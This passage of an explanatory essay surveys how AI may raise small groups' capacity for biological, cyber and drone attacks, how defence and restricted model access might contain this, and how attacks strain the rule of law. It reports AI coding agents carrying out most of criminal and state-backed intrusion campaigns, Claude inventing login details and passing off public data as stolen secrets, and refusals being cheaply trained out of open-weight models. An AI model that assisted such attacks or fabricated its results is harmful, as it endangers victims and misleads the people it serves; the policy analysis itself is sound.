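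Other results slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit may be the most useful figure in the study, because it suggests that mid-2025 models are unlikely to have tripled a beginner's chance of success.

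The trial was too small. It was designed for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Participants also received a laboratory and materials, so even the nine who finished didn't show that they could do it on their own. But a determined attacker could spend longer than the trial's eight weeks, or pay someone for help.

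Smaller laboratory trials don't settle the matter, because with ten or fewer participants they would miss anything but a very large effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, five people had AI and five didn't, and the results leaned towards the AI group. The same comparison includes an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic in 2025 that found no evidence of a benefit.

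Few people succeeded in the big trial. A popular explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up only by doing the work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice was also to blame. The paper examined a planning step that participants did entirely on a computer. In the AI group, 60 people reached this step, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as getting it right. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

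Rodriguez and colleagues found from the participants' notebooks that 31 of the 60 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could not have worked, often after an AI model had given them wrong advice. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%. The comparable figure in the original analysis was 12 out of 56, or 21%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they answer badly worded questions better.

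This is a good reason to expect newer models to have a larger effect, though 41% is probably too high a forecast for beginners in general. The people who got the plan right may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and this was only one of the three central tasks.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) are more worried. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they and their colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. In the 2025 trial, over half of the people who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which the designers had expected to be hard without a mentor. This result supports the paper's argument, but most of those people still couldn't finish the full sequence.

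Most newer trials have tested planning rather than laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which beginners had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 virus, using either the company's new model Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result. It was also designed to test whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3, not whether either model helps more than a search engine. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

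A large gain in laboratory skill might raise the overall danger by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. This is plausible because an attacker would still need materials and a way to deliver the weapon, and trained people can cause outbreaks too.

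### What trained biologists gain

Trained people can get more out of the same models because they know what to ask and can spot more of the models' errors. In one case, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 propose changes to a standard laboratory method over several rounds of experiments, and the method became 79 times more efficient.

Planning a dangerous project from start to finish is harder. In a trial published in April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave biologists with PhDs but no weapons background 16 hours to write a complete plan for making a difficult virus. Graders checked for 18 kinds of error, any one of which would ruin the attempt. Twelve people using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 errors on average, while ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than six people who had only the internet.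 Nobody produced a complete plan, and the best submission still contained two fatal errors. Anthropic said that even a perfect plan would leave a lot of difficult laboratory work to do.

Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to give significant help to people with basic scientific training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls this a conservative judgement, since it is hard to say with confidence whether the model is that capable. Anthropic doesn't think the model can replace the few specialists who could help a well-funded team develop a new weapon. When it assessed an earlier model, Mythos 5, in June 2026, it called that decision "much less clear" than before, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

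Biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Its weaknesses would probably hurt beginners most. Until somebody challenged them, its answers described practical obstacles as no problem, and some of the quantities it gave were guesses. People who knew how to question it caught more of these errors, while others built them into their plans. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and used small panels. The chemistry panel had only three experts, who disagreed sharply.

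Progress since then has been steady. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's November results for the next version, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that teams using the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without it, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model can't yet replace top weapons specialists, but he doubts that tests like these would give advance warning of one that could.

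Outside testers have found a similar split between routine and creative work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared AI agents with PhD biologists on practical computer tasks. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures but were less consistent on tasks that needed biological creativity. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, the model scored above every human expert on knowledge tests, but its results on longer tasks were less conclusive.

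Known cases of worrying use also involve people with training. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, summarises five cases, disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Five cases from one company can't show how common such use is, and a company's count would miss people running an open-weight model on their own computers.

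### Computer attacks

A computer attack does not require most of the physical steps. The attacker needs no laboratory and delivers the attack by sending data over a network. An AI agent, a model that can run programs and act on the results, can therefore carry out much of the attack itself.

Criminals were already using AI agents to carry out attacks in 2025. That August, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* described a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal then demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The report also described someone who sold ransomware, software that locks up a victim's files, for $400 to $1,200, but apparently couldn't write working malware without AI. The second case is fairly direct evidence that AI gave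 a beginner an ability that used to take training.

State attackers have automated even more of the work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The group broke into only a few of the targets. Claude sometimes made up login details or presented public information as stolen secrets, so the attackers had to check its results.

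These cases show what attackers did with AI, but not how well they would have done without it. Nobody has published a trial comparing criminals who use AI with criminals who have only the internet. Anthropic could also identify only those attackers who used its own models and were caught.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models in 2025 could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It estimated that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

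Anthropic found its 2026 model Mythos 5 far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as exploit development, which means writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that without safeguards people could use the model to cause serious damage. The company first offered the less restricted version to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

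Restricting one version of a model doesn't keep the underlying ability rare for long. By September the generally available Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), though the company saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model offered in two versions, with stronger cyber and biology safeguards on the public one. The public can therefore already use a highly capable model, with safeguards between ordinary users and its most dangerous abilities.

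### The RSA records

Cryptography provides a good example of a rare ability becoming easier to acquire. RSA encryption relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. Researchers measure progress by factoring a published set of challenge numbers. In 2020, a team of academics factored an 829-bit number, a record that stood for six years.

Two people then broke it 16 days apart, as the trade site PostQuantum reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on September 3 with the company's Devin agent. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on September 19 with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and both men used otherwise idle machines.

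For the best known method on ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a number *N* grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, 896 bits takes about seven times as much work as 829 bits, and 1,024 bits takes about thirty times as much as 896. Weis said that many organisations with large collections of processors could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still use. Today's standard 2,048-bit keys are safe from this method because they would take tens of billions of times more work than the new record.

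Lu and Weis were professionals at AI companies with a lot of expensive hardware, so their records are weak evidence of what a beginner could do. But the records show that one skilled person with an agent can now take on a project that used to need a specialist team. The main remaining obstacle is computing power, which an attacker might rent or steal.

### Drones

Armed groups mostly attach explosives to cheap commercial drones and fly them by hand. This is still far from Stuart Russell's scenario, in which a handful of people release millions of tiny drones that find their own victims.

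Criminal and insurgent groups already use drones in attacks, some of them deadly. In August 2025, a drone attack brought down a police helicopter in Antioquia, Colombia, killing at least 12 officers. President Gustavo Petro blamed dissidents from the FARC guerrilla movement. That October, members of the Comando Vermelho gang dropped explosives from drones on police during a raid in Rio de Janeiro, and attackers in Tijuana, Mexico, used drones to bomb a state prosecutor's building. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, has used drones against soldiers and militias in Mali and Burkina Faso.

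Hardly any of this depends on AI. Software keeps consumer drones stable, but a person generally chooses the target and steers by video. These weapons have spread far more because of cheap motors, cameras and batteries, and because armed groups copied techniques from other wars, especially the one in Ukraine.

AI could matter more if groups outside government obtained the guidance software that armies use. Some of it can lock on to a target and finish the flight after jamming has cut the pilot's signal, which would make jamming a weaker defence against small drones, and it is one of the main ones. Fully autonomous targeting would be a bigger change, because an attacker could then launch more drones without recruiting more pilots. For now, an attack by a thousand drones still takes a great many people, unlike in Russell's scenario.

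### Comparing the three

| | Biology | Computer attacks | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Controlled trials and expert ratings | Cases that companies caught, and tests of models | Reports of attacks |
| Gain for beginners | Large on paper; unproven in the laboratory | Working malware in at least one known case | Cheap aircraft, mostly without AI's help |
| Gain for experts | Faster research and planning | Automation of most of a campaign | Some automatic guidance, mainly for armies |
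| Remaining bottlenecks | Materials, laboratory work and delivery | Safeguards, computing power and reliable agents | Pilots, explosives and small payloads |

Researchers have measured the spread of dangerous ability most carefully in biology, though Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, cautions that the tests used there still fall short of estimating real-world risk. For computer attacks, researchers have to infer this spread from test scores and from the criminals who got caught. Drones have clearly spread, but AI explains little of their spread so far.

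The possible damage differs even more. A drone attack with human pilots or a stolen database would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold of 15% of humanity. A contagious disease could come closer, because it keeps spreading after the attack ends. A mistaken estimate would therefore do the most harm in biology, where the best laboratory evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced several times. If newer models no longer give the bad advice that held back the 2025 participants, the main remaining obstacles are laboratory work, materials and delivery.

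## Can defence and restricted access contain the threat without watching everyone?

A free country has little reason to watch everyone if something less intrusive would prevent these attacks or make them survivable. It could invest in defence, making people and systems harder to hurt, or restrict access, keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities away from people who might misuse them. Bostrom doubted that such measures could handle every weapon people might invent, but they might handle the ones that AI is bringing closer.

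### How the offence–defence balance changes

The offence–defence balance is the cost of attacking successfully relative to the cost of preventing or withstanding the attack. If an army must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. Half a border wall is nearly useless because attackers can go around it, so a whole wall is much more than twice as good. France didn't extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

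Software works in a similar way. A "zero day" is a flaw that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users don't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, and both sides search at random. Each flaw the attackers find has a *D*/*N* chance of being one that the defenders have also found and fixed. The number the attackers can expect to use is therefore

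*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can still use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search more for flaws, the attackers benefit until each side has found half of them, and after that the defenders benefit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

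Defenders gain the most from finding the last few flaws. Attackers must find *N*/(*N* − *D*) flaws on average to get one they can use. If there are 100 flaws in total, that is one when the defenders have found none, two when they have found 50, 50 when they have found 98 and 100 when they have found 99. The defenders' first 50 discoveries together double the attackers' work, and the 99th doubles it on its own. Once the defenders have found all 100, the attackers have none left to use.

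This model is simple, and its assumptions don't all favour the same side. If attackers and defenders use the same AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defenders. But the model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, while companies release new code all the time. The stock of flaws runs out only if defenders find them faster than programmers create them, in which case Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would have a decisive advantage.

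In some contests, scaling up never favours the defender. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80% of the time. About two missiles out of 10 get through, or 200 out of 1,000. The ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, so a bigger exchange is always worse for it. Drones might be different because defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think these drones could conceivably fill the air around a target, but are far from certain. They left attacks with germs for future work.

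Tabarrok (2023) takes a more optimistic view in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, arguing that new technology seldom moves the balance between offence and defence much. Part of the evidence is that death rates from war show no clear long-run trend. O'Keefe (2024) replies in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. This seems right. Nuclear weapons gave attackers an enormous advantage, but few people have died from them since 1945, partly because governments, unlike the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, fear retaliation.

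### Finding and fixing software flaws

For years, programs have been better than people at finding certain software flaws. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, which feed other programs huge numbers of strange inputs to see what makes them crash. Anyone can download a fuzzer, but they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that such transitions are painless. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

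A fuzzer can find flaws but can't show that none remain. Formal verification can rule out certain kinds of flaw by proving mathematically that a program has some property for every permitted input. But it took a lot of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

AI is well suited to writing these proofs even though it makes mistakes. A small, reliable program checks each proof and rejects any that are invalid, so the AI can keep trying until one passes (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025). In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (code that many other programs reuse). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs came to 180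 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

The guarantees are narrower than those numbers suggest. They cover only 239 entry points to the libraries and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They also depend on mathematical models of one type of processor and of Linux. A program that can't crash may still do the wrong thing, and no proof about a library will stop an employee from giving a password to a fraudster. But within those limits the proofs rule out a whole class of flaws, which puts the defender in the bottom row of the table.

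Finding a flaw does little good until people install the fix. Publishing a fix can even increase the danger for a while, because attackers can study it to work out what was wrong and then target anyone who hasn't installed it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that power grids and water systems can go unpatched for years or even decades. Some have to run without interruption, and others depend on old software whose developer has gone out of business. A web browser that updates itself every few weeks is much easier to defend. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

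Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) explains that organisations are racing to patch flaws that AI tools have found, and that this rush can also cause faults. In November 2026 a series of faults hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). The aviation fault caused the longest nationwide halt to flights in 25 years. The director of national intelligence blamed rushed patching of this kind for the NSA's outage. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer.

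This is fairly weak evidence that AI is already making software less reliable. The Trump administration saw no sign that the outages were connected or that criminals had caused them, and only the NSA's outage is directly linked to the rush. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, expects more outages as AI agents find more flaws. Even so, a few hours without email is worth accepting if it prevents a serious attack on a hospital or a power grid.

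### Stopping a disease

Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in biology. A germ copies itself, so it can spread around the world before anyone develops a vaccine, and many viruses still have no cure. This is a good argument against relying on treatments alone, but a weaker one against measures that stop an attacker from making the germ or stop it from spreading.

One such measure is DNA synthesis screening. The companies that make DNA for many laboratories can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. An attacker might look for a company that doesn't screen, split an order between several companies, or buy a machine and make the DNA at home. The list also can't include sequences that nobody yet knows are dangerous. Still, screening checks only the customers of one industry, which is far less intrusive than watching the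 whole population.

Disease monitoring would help once an outbreak had started. Laboratories can test samples from patients or travellers, or look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage. Early detection matters a lot because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an outbreak noticed two weeks earlier will have infected about 25 times fewer people. Sewage monitoring doesn't need to identify anyone, because each sample mixes waste from thousands of people. However, monitoring only gives governments more time to respond, and they would have to use that time well.

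Clean indoor air could slow the spread of an airborne disease before anyone notices it. Building operators can bring in more outside air, filter indoor air, or use ultraviolet light to disable germs. If each infected person would normally infect *R* others, an outbreak shrinks when precautions prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of those infections. That is two-thirds when *R* is 3 and 90% when *R* is 10.

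Clean air alone probably wouldn't reach these levels, since people also infect each other at close range, but it could be combined with other measures. For illustration, if *R* is 3, cleaner air that halved transmission would bring it down to 1.5, and masks that cut the remaining transmission by 40% would bring it to 0.9, low enough for the outbreak to die out. Several imperfect defences can therefore be worth having.

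### Fireproofing the world

The physicist Michael Nielsen compares this approach to how societies deal with fire. People build with safer materials, follow fire codes, install alarms and pay for fire brigades, rather than trying to invent a match that can't burn down a house. According to Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, or over $900 per American.

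By that standard, protecting buildings against disease doesn't sound absurd. Nielsen credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the half-joking observation that space in a high-security biology laboratory costs about $1,000 per square foot, within a small multiple of San Francisco property prices. Nielsen suggests that a society frightened enough by biological disasters might be able to afford much safer buildings.

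The comparison has weaknesses. Most fires start by accident, whereas an attacker can look for the building with the worst ventilation. Countries also took generations to develop their fire codes and replace their old buildings. Nielsen accepts that defences which depend on the whole of society develop only as fast as institutions change, and that AI could speed up the discovery of new threats without speeding up the defences.

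Another problem is who would pay for defences. Nielsen argues that companies supply plenty of safety when their own customers quickly notice its absence. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years, partly because crashes are bad for business. Companies have much less reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits strangers. A restaurant that installs good air filters helps people who may never eat there, so governments would probably have to pay for the filters or require them.

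Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned the idea of favouring defence into a wider programme that he called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect them, especially those that don't require a central authority. His list includes tougher physical infrastructure, protection against disease, secure software and better ways for people to judge what is true. He thinks freedom does better where defence is easy, citing mountainous Switzerland as one example.

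Defensive technologies such as air filters and verified software are an attractive alternative to surveillance because they protect people without anyone needing to know who might attack them. However, it can be hard to tell which technologies are defensive, since an AI system that finds a software flaw for a hospital can also find it for a blackmailer.

There may also be weapons that no defence can stop. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) calls cheap and simple methods of causing catastrophe "recipes for ruin". Most are dangerous only in certain conditions. A germ that would kill one population, for example, might do nothing to another that was immune. But a few might be extremely hard to defend against in any conditions. His deliberately far-fetched example is an easy way to make a large black hole on Earth, where the only protection would be to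 avoid the research that led to it. Bostrom's easily made atomic bomb is nearly as bad, since no building code would save a city from it. Defence therefore makes surveillance less necessary for diseases and computer attacks, but it doesn't refute the vulnerable world hypothesis.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that technologies that favour defence should spread widely, but that governments should limit those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe, as they do with enriched uranium. They would include AI able to engineer a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure in the restricted group.

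Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to license sales of the most advanced AI chips, track the chips and punish smuggling. They want AI companies to protect their models' weights, the numbers that determine what a model can do, from terrorists and disloyal employees. They don't think companies could keep the weights from a superpower without crippling themselves. Under the plan, companies would also prevent their customers from misusing the models.

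Companies would train a model to refuse customers' dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, interrupt it when its internal activity looks dangerous, check customers' identities and monitor what they do. If each of these five safeguards stopped 70% of attempts and they failed independently, only 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of attempts would get past all five. Real safeguards are less independent, since one good cover story might get past several of them, but together they should still stop more attempts than any one alone.

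Vetted access exempts people with a good reason from some of the restrictions on a model. A virologist who studies dangerous germs could prove who she is and then use abilities that the company blocks for anonymous accounts, and the company could cut her off if she misused them. Staged release gives trusted defenders a new model before everyone else. For example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in April 2026.

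Garfinkel and Dafoe's model helps explain why a head start is useful. If attackers and defenders have each found 50 of a program's 100 flaws, attackers can use about 25. If defenders have already found 90 by the time attackers find 50, attackers can use about five. Early access could therefore take defenders past the stage at which better tools mostly help attackers.

### How long does the head start last?

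Open-weight models are the biggest difficulty for this plan. Identity checks, filters and monitoring run on the company's computers, so they do nothing when someone runs a model on a different machine. Users can often remove a model's refusals with a little more training. Nielsen notes that in the exercise by Gopal and colleagues, the extra training that made Llama 2 more useful to would-be attackers cost only a few hundred dollars.

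Leaving dangerous material out of the training data isn't secure either. The Arc Institute trained its biological model Evo 2 on about 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Evo 2 was then very bad at generating human viruses. But the developers released the model and the training code, and warned that further training might undo the precaution. Gene therapy companies have a good commercial reason to do that training, because they need viruses that can enter human cells.

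Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international agreement not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. It would have to include China, whose developers produce the best open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues think rival governments could agree because none of them gains from arming terrorists. Governments did cooperate to secure Soviet nuclear material after the Cold War. But unlike uranium, model weights are easy to copy, so a single release would make the agreement useless for that model.

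Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting access gives defenders very little time. They estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those available to the public, but they don't measure this gap. It may well be different for the skills that matter most to an attacker, such as planning laboratory work. If their estimate is about right, defenders would have enough time to patch a browser but far too little to improve air quality in a country's schools.

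They prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They would fund AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, reward people who report flaws, and improve screening of DNA orders. Their earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that defences against ordinary bioterrorism would also work against attackers who use AI.

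That argument somewhat understates the risk, because AI could increase the number of capable attackers. If screening misses one dangerous order in 100 and five attackers each place one order, the chance of missing at least one is about 5%. With 200 attackers, it rises to about 87%. If the number of attackers grew, defences would have to improve just to keep the risk the same.

The two camps partly agree about restricting access to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues say that keeping AI from rogue actors is not a permanent solution but gives governments time to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access might help in the short run. The camps disagree more about whether governments would use that time. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with little help from others. Kapoor and Narayanan fear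 that politicians will choose the restrictions and neglect resilience, making the damage worse when dangerous models eventually spread.

### Who gets to use the restricted models?

Restricting AI could also make a few companies and governments too powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *AI as Normal Technology* that restrictions would reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same few models. Attackers who found a flaw in one model could exploit it across the products that use it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at those few companies would have the deep access that good safety research needs. If governments also decided who could release a model, they would gain lasting power over what people may build and publish.

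Kapoor and Narayanan point to the American government's attempts to restrict encryption. Officials limited exports of encryption software, proposed giving the government a way to read private messages, and investigated a programmer who had released his own software. The government and the courts eventually dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The case is a useful warning about blocking a technology too early, but encryption is mainly defensive, so Hendrycks and colleagues' rule would also have favoured letting it spread. It is much weaker evidence against restricting a model that can help someone make a virus.

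In Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor model, restrictions could strengthen the state and its favoured companies while everyone else fell behind. Wide access would give citizens more power to check their rulers, but it would also give criminals the same tools. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that open models could make a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, harder to control. A rule that restricted only expert help with pandemic weapons would be much less likely to concentrate power than one that required a licence for every advanced model.

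Restricted access also requires some surveillance. A company that vets its customers has to know who they are and keep some watch on what they ask. That is tolerable for a small number of virologists, but more worrying if ordinary models can do dangerous things, because companies would then need to monitor nearly everyone who uses AI. If training gets cheap enough for small groups to build such models themselves, governments that still wanted to stop them would have to monitor much more than the big data centres.

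## How do attacks by small groups weaken the rule of law?

Some attacks will get past even good defences, and they can damage the rule of law in two ways. If the state can't catch the attackers, the law goes unenforced and people may turn to companies, gangs or militias for protection. If the government uses any means to catch them, it may escape the courts and rules that normally limit it.

### When the state can't protect people

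In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Benjamin Wittes, who edits the national security site Lawfare, and Gabriella Blum, who teaches law at Harvard, argue that governments will lose legitimacy if they can no longer protect people from harm. They describe "many-to-many" threats, in which anyone can attack anyone else from anywhere. Police struggle with these threats because their authority mostly stops at the border. The Californian blackmailer whom Torres described in Nautilus comes from this book, where Wittes and Blum imagine him working from Nigeria instead.

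Sometimes it isn't clear who should respond to an attack. American University's *Book Review* describes OxOmar, a hacker who claimed to be Saudi, attacked thousands of Israelis online and vowed to destroy Israel. A government could treat him as a criminal, a terrorist or an enemy in a war, and each choice would bring in different agencies with different legal powers.

Wittes and Blum worry that the state could end up "toothless in a sea of super-empowered smaller fishes", but they don't expect it to disappear. They think only states have both the ability to disrupt attacks and a reason to cooperate across borders. They would give governments more surveillance powers, make manufacturers build in safety features, and set rules on who pays when software is insecure. They draw a comparison with Rome's roads, which helped bandits as well as travellers until the Romans began to patrol them.

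The economist Samuel Hammond, a co-author of the paper by Bullock and colleagues, has less faith in the state. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, he predicts that AI will make slow governments either fragment or shrink to a few core functions. Private organisations would take over much of the rest, including protection against people who misuse AI.

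Hammond starts from transaction costs, the effort and expense of finding other people, bargaining with them and checking that they keep their word. Governments exist partly because they reduce these costs. Taxing polluters, for example, is easier than having everyone who breathes their smoke negotiate with them. AI could make monitoring and enforcement much cheaper, but Hammond expects private organisations to adopt it faster than governments, partly because constitutional rights bind them less. If someone invented a nearly perfect lie detector, the Fifth Amendment would stop American prosecutors from forcing a suspect to use it, but an employer could secretly analyse a recording of a worker's face.

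In Hammond's scenario, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the American courts in the early 2030s, and civil disputes increasingly go to private arbitration. Later that decade, neighbourhoods buy their own drones and share cameras that recognise known burglars. After 2040, many cities become company towns that scan vehicles at checkpoints and test sewage for engineered germs, while militias roam the countryside. Hammond writes that America would be a failed state without these enclaves.

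This is speculation, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the American government would hardly change. The United States already has more private security guards than police officers, and its courts still function, so private protection isn't in itself a sign of collapse. The rule of law is in danger when the same private body writes the rules, judges the disputes and uses the force, and nobody outside it can hear an appeal. Protection would also depend on money, and a burglar who avoids a guarded neighbourhood may go to one that can't afford guards.

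### Armed groups that take the state's place

In Afghanistan, an armed group displaced the state. According to Hammond, mountains sheltered insurgents and clan loyalties made impersonal institutions hard to build, which let the Taliban offer order where the government didn't. During their war against the American-backed government, the Taliban ran their own courts, and many villagers used them because they were quicker and less corrupt than the official ones. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. Because their courts answered to the movement, Afghans got a kind of order but no independent judge to protect them from the Taliban.

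The comparison between the Taliban and AI-assisted attackers is limited. The Taliban had tens of thousands of fighters and held territory, so it could settle land disputes in a way that a lone attacker with a virus can't. Small groups can show that a state is weak, but a rival must be ready to take over for the state to be replaced. Without one, the existing government may gain power.

This happened in El Salvador, where gangs had controlled whole neighbourhoods and extorted money from residents. After gangs killed 87 people in three days in March 2022, the legislature declared a state of exception that suspended several legal rights, and then kept renewing it. Police arrested more than 80,000 people. The murder rate, which had already been falling, fell very low. President Nayib Bukele won re-election easily in 2024, after judges appointed by his allies let him run despite a constitutional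 limit on consecutive terms. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, lists the "rolling state of exception" as an abuse of emergency law that restricts expression and association. Many Salvadorans are much safer from gangs but have less protection from the state.

### The United States after September 2001

The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Some of the American government's responses lasted much longer than others:

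| Measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| National emergency, declared on September 14, 2001 | Presidents of both parties have kept renewing it |
| Sixteen temporary powers in the Patriot Act of October 2001 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006; the other two expired in 2020 |
| Holding an American citizen as an "enemy combatant" without a hearing | The Supreme Court required a hearing in 2004 |
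| Military tribunals set up by presidential order | The Supreme Court struck them down in 2006; Congress then authorised new ones |
| A 2006 law stopping foreign detainees from challenging their detention in federal court | The Supreme Court struck it down in 2008, for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay |
| Detention without trial at Guantánamo Bay | Of about 780 prisoners, 15 remained in early 2025 |

The courts did restrain the government, but slowly. The first prisoners reached Guantánamo in January 2002. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that they could petition federal judges, and Congress responded by trying to take away the judges' power to hear those petitions. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) the Court held that President George W. Bush's tribunals broke American military law and the Geneva Conventions, and within four months Congress passed a law allowing new ones. The Court did not rule until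 2008, in *Boumediene v. Bush*, that the prisoners had a constitutional right to challenge their detention. Prisoners held since January 2002 had by then waited more than six years, and the ruling gave them a hearing but did not order their release.

The authorities also rounded up hundreds of foreigners in the United States, most of them Muslims, and held some for months without charge. *Does Terror Threaten Human Rights?* (Dreher, Gassebner and Siemers, 2007) cites a report that the roundup didn't find a single terrorist.

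ERC Securing Europe, a research project on the history of security, asks whether the state of emergency is becoming the "new normal". Congress made most of the Patriot Act's temporary powers permanent, which gives some support to that worry. But elections continued, and a president who had just won a second term lost important cases in court and obeyed the rulings.

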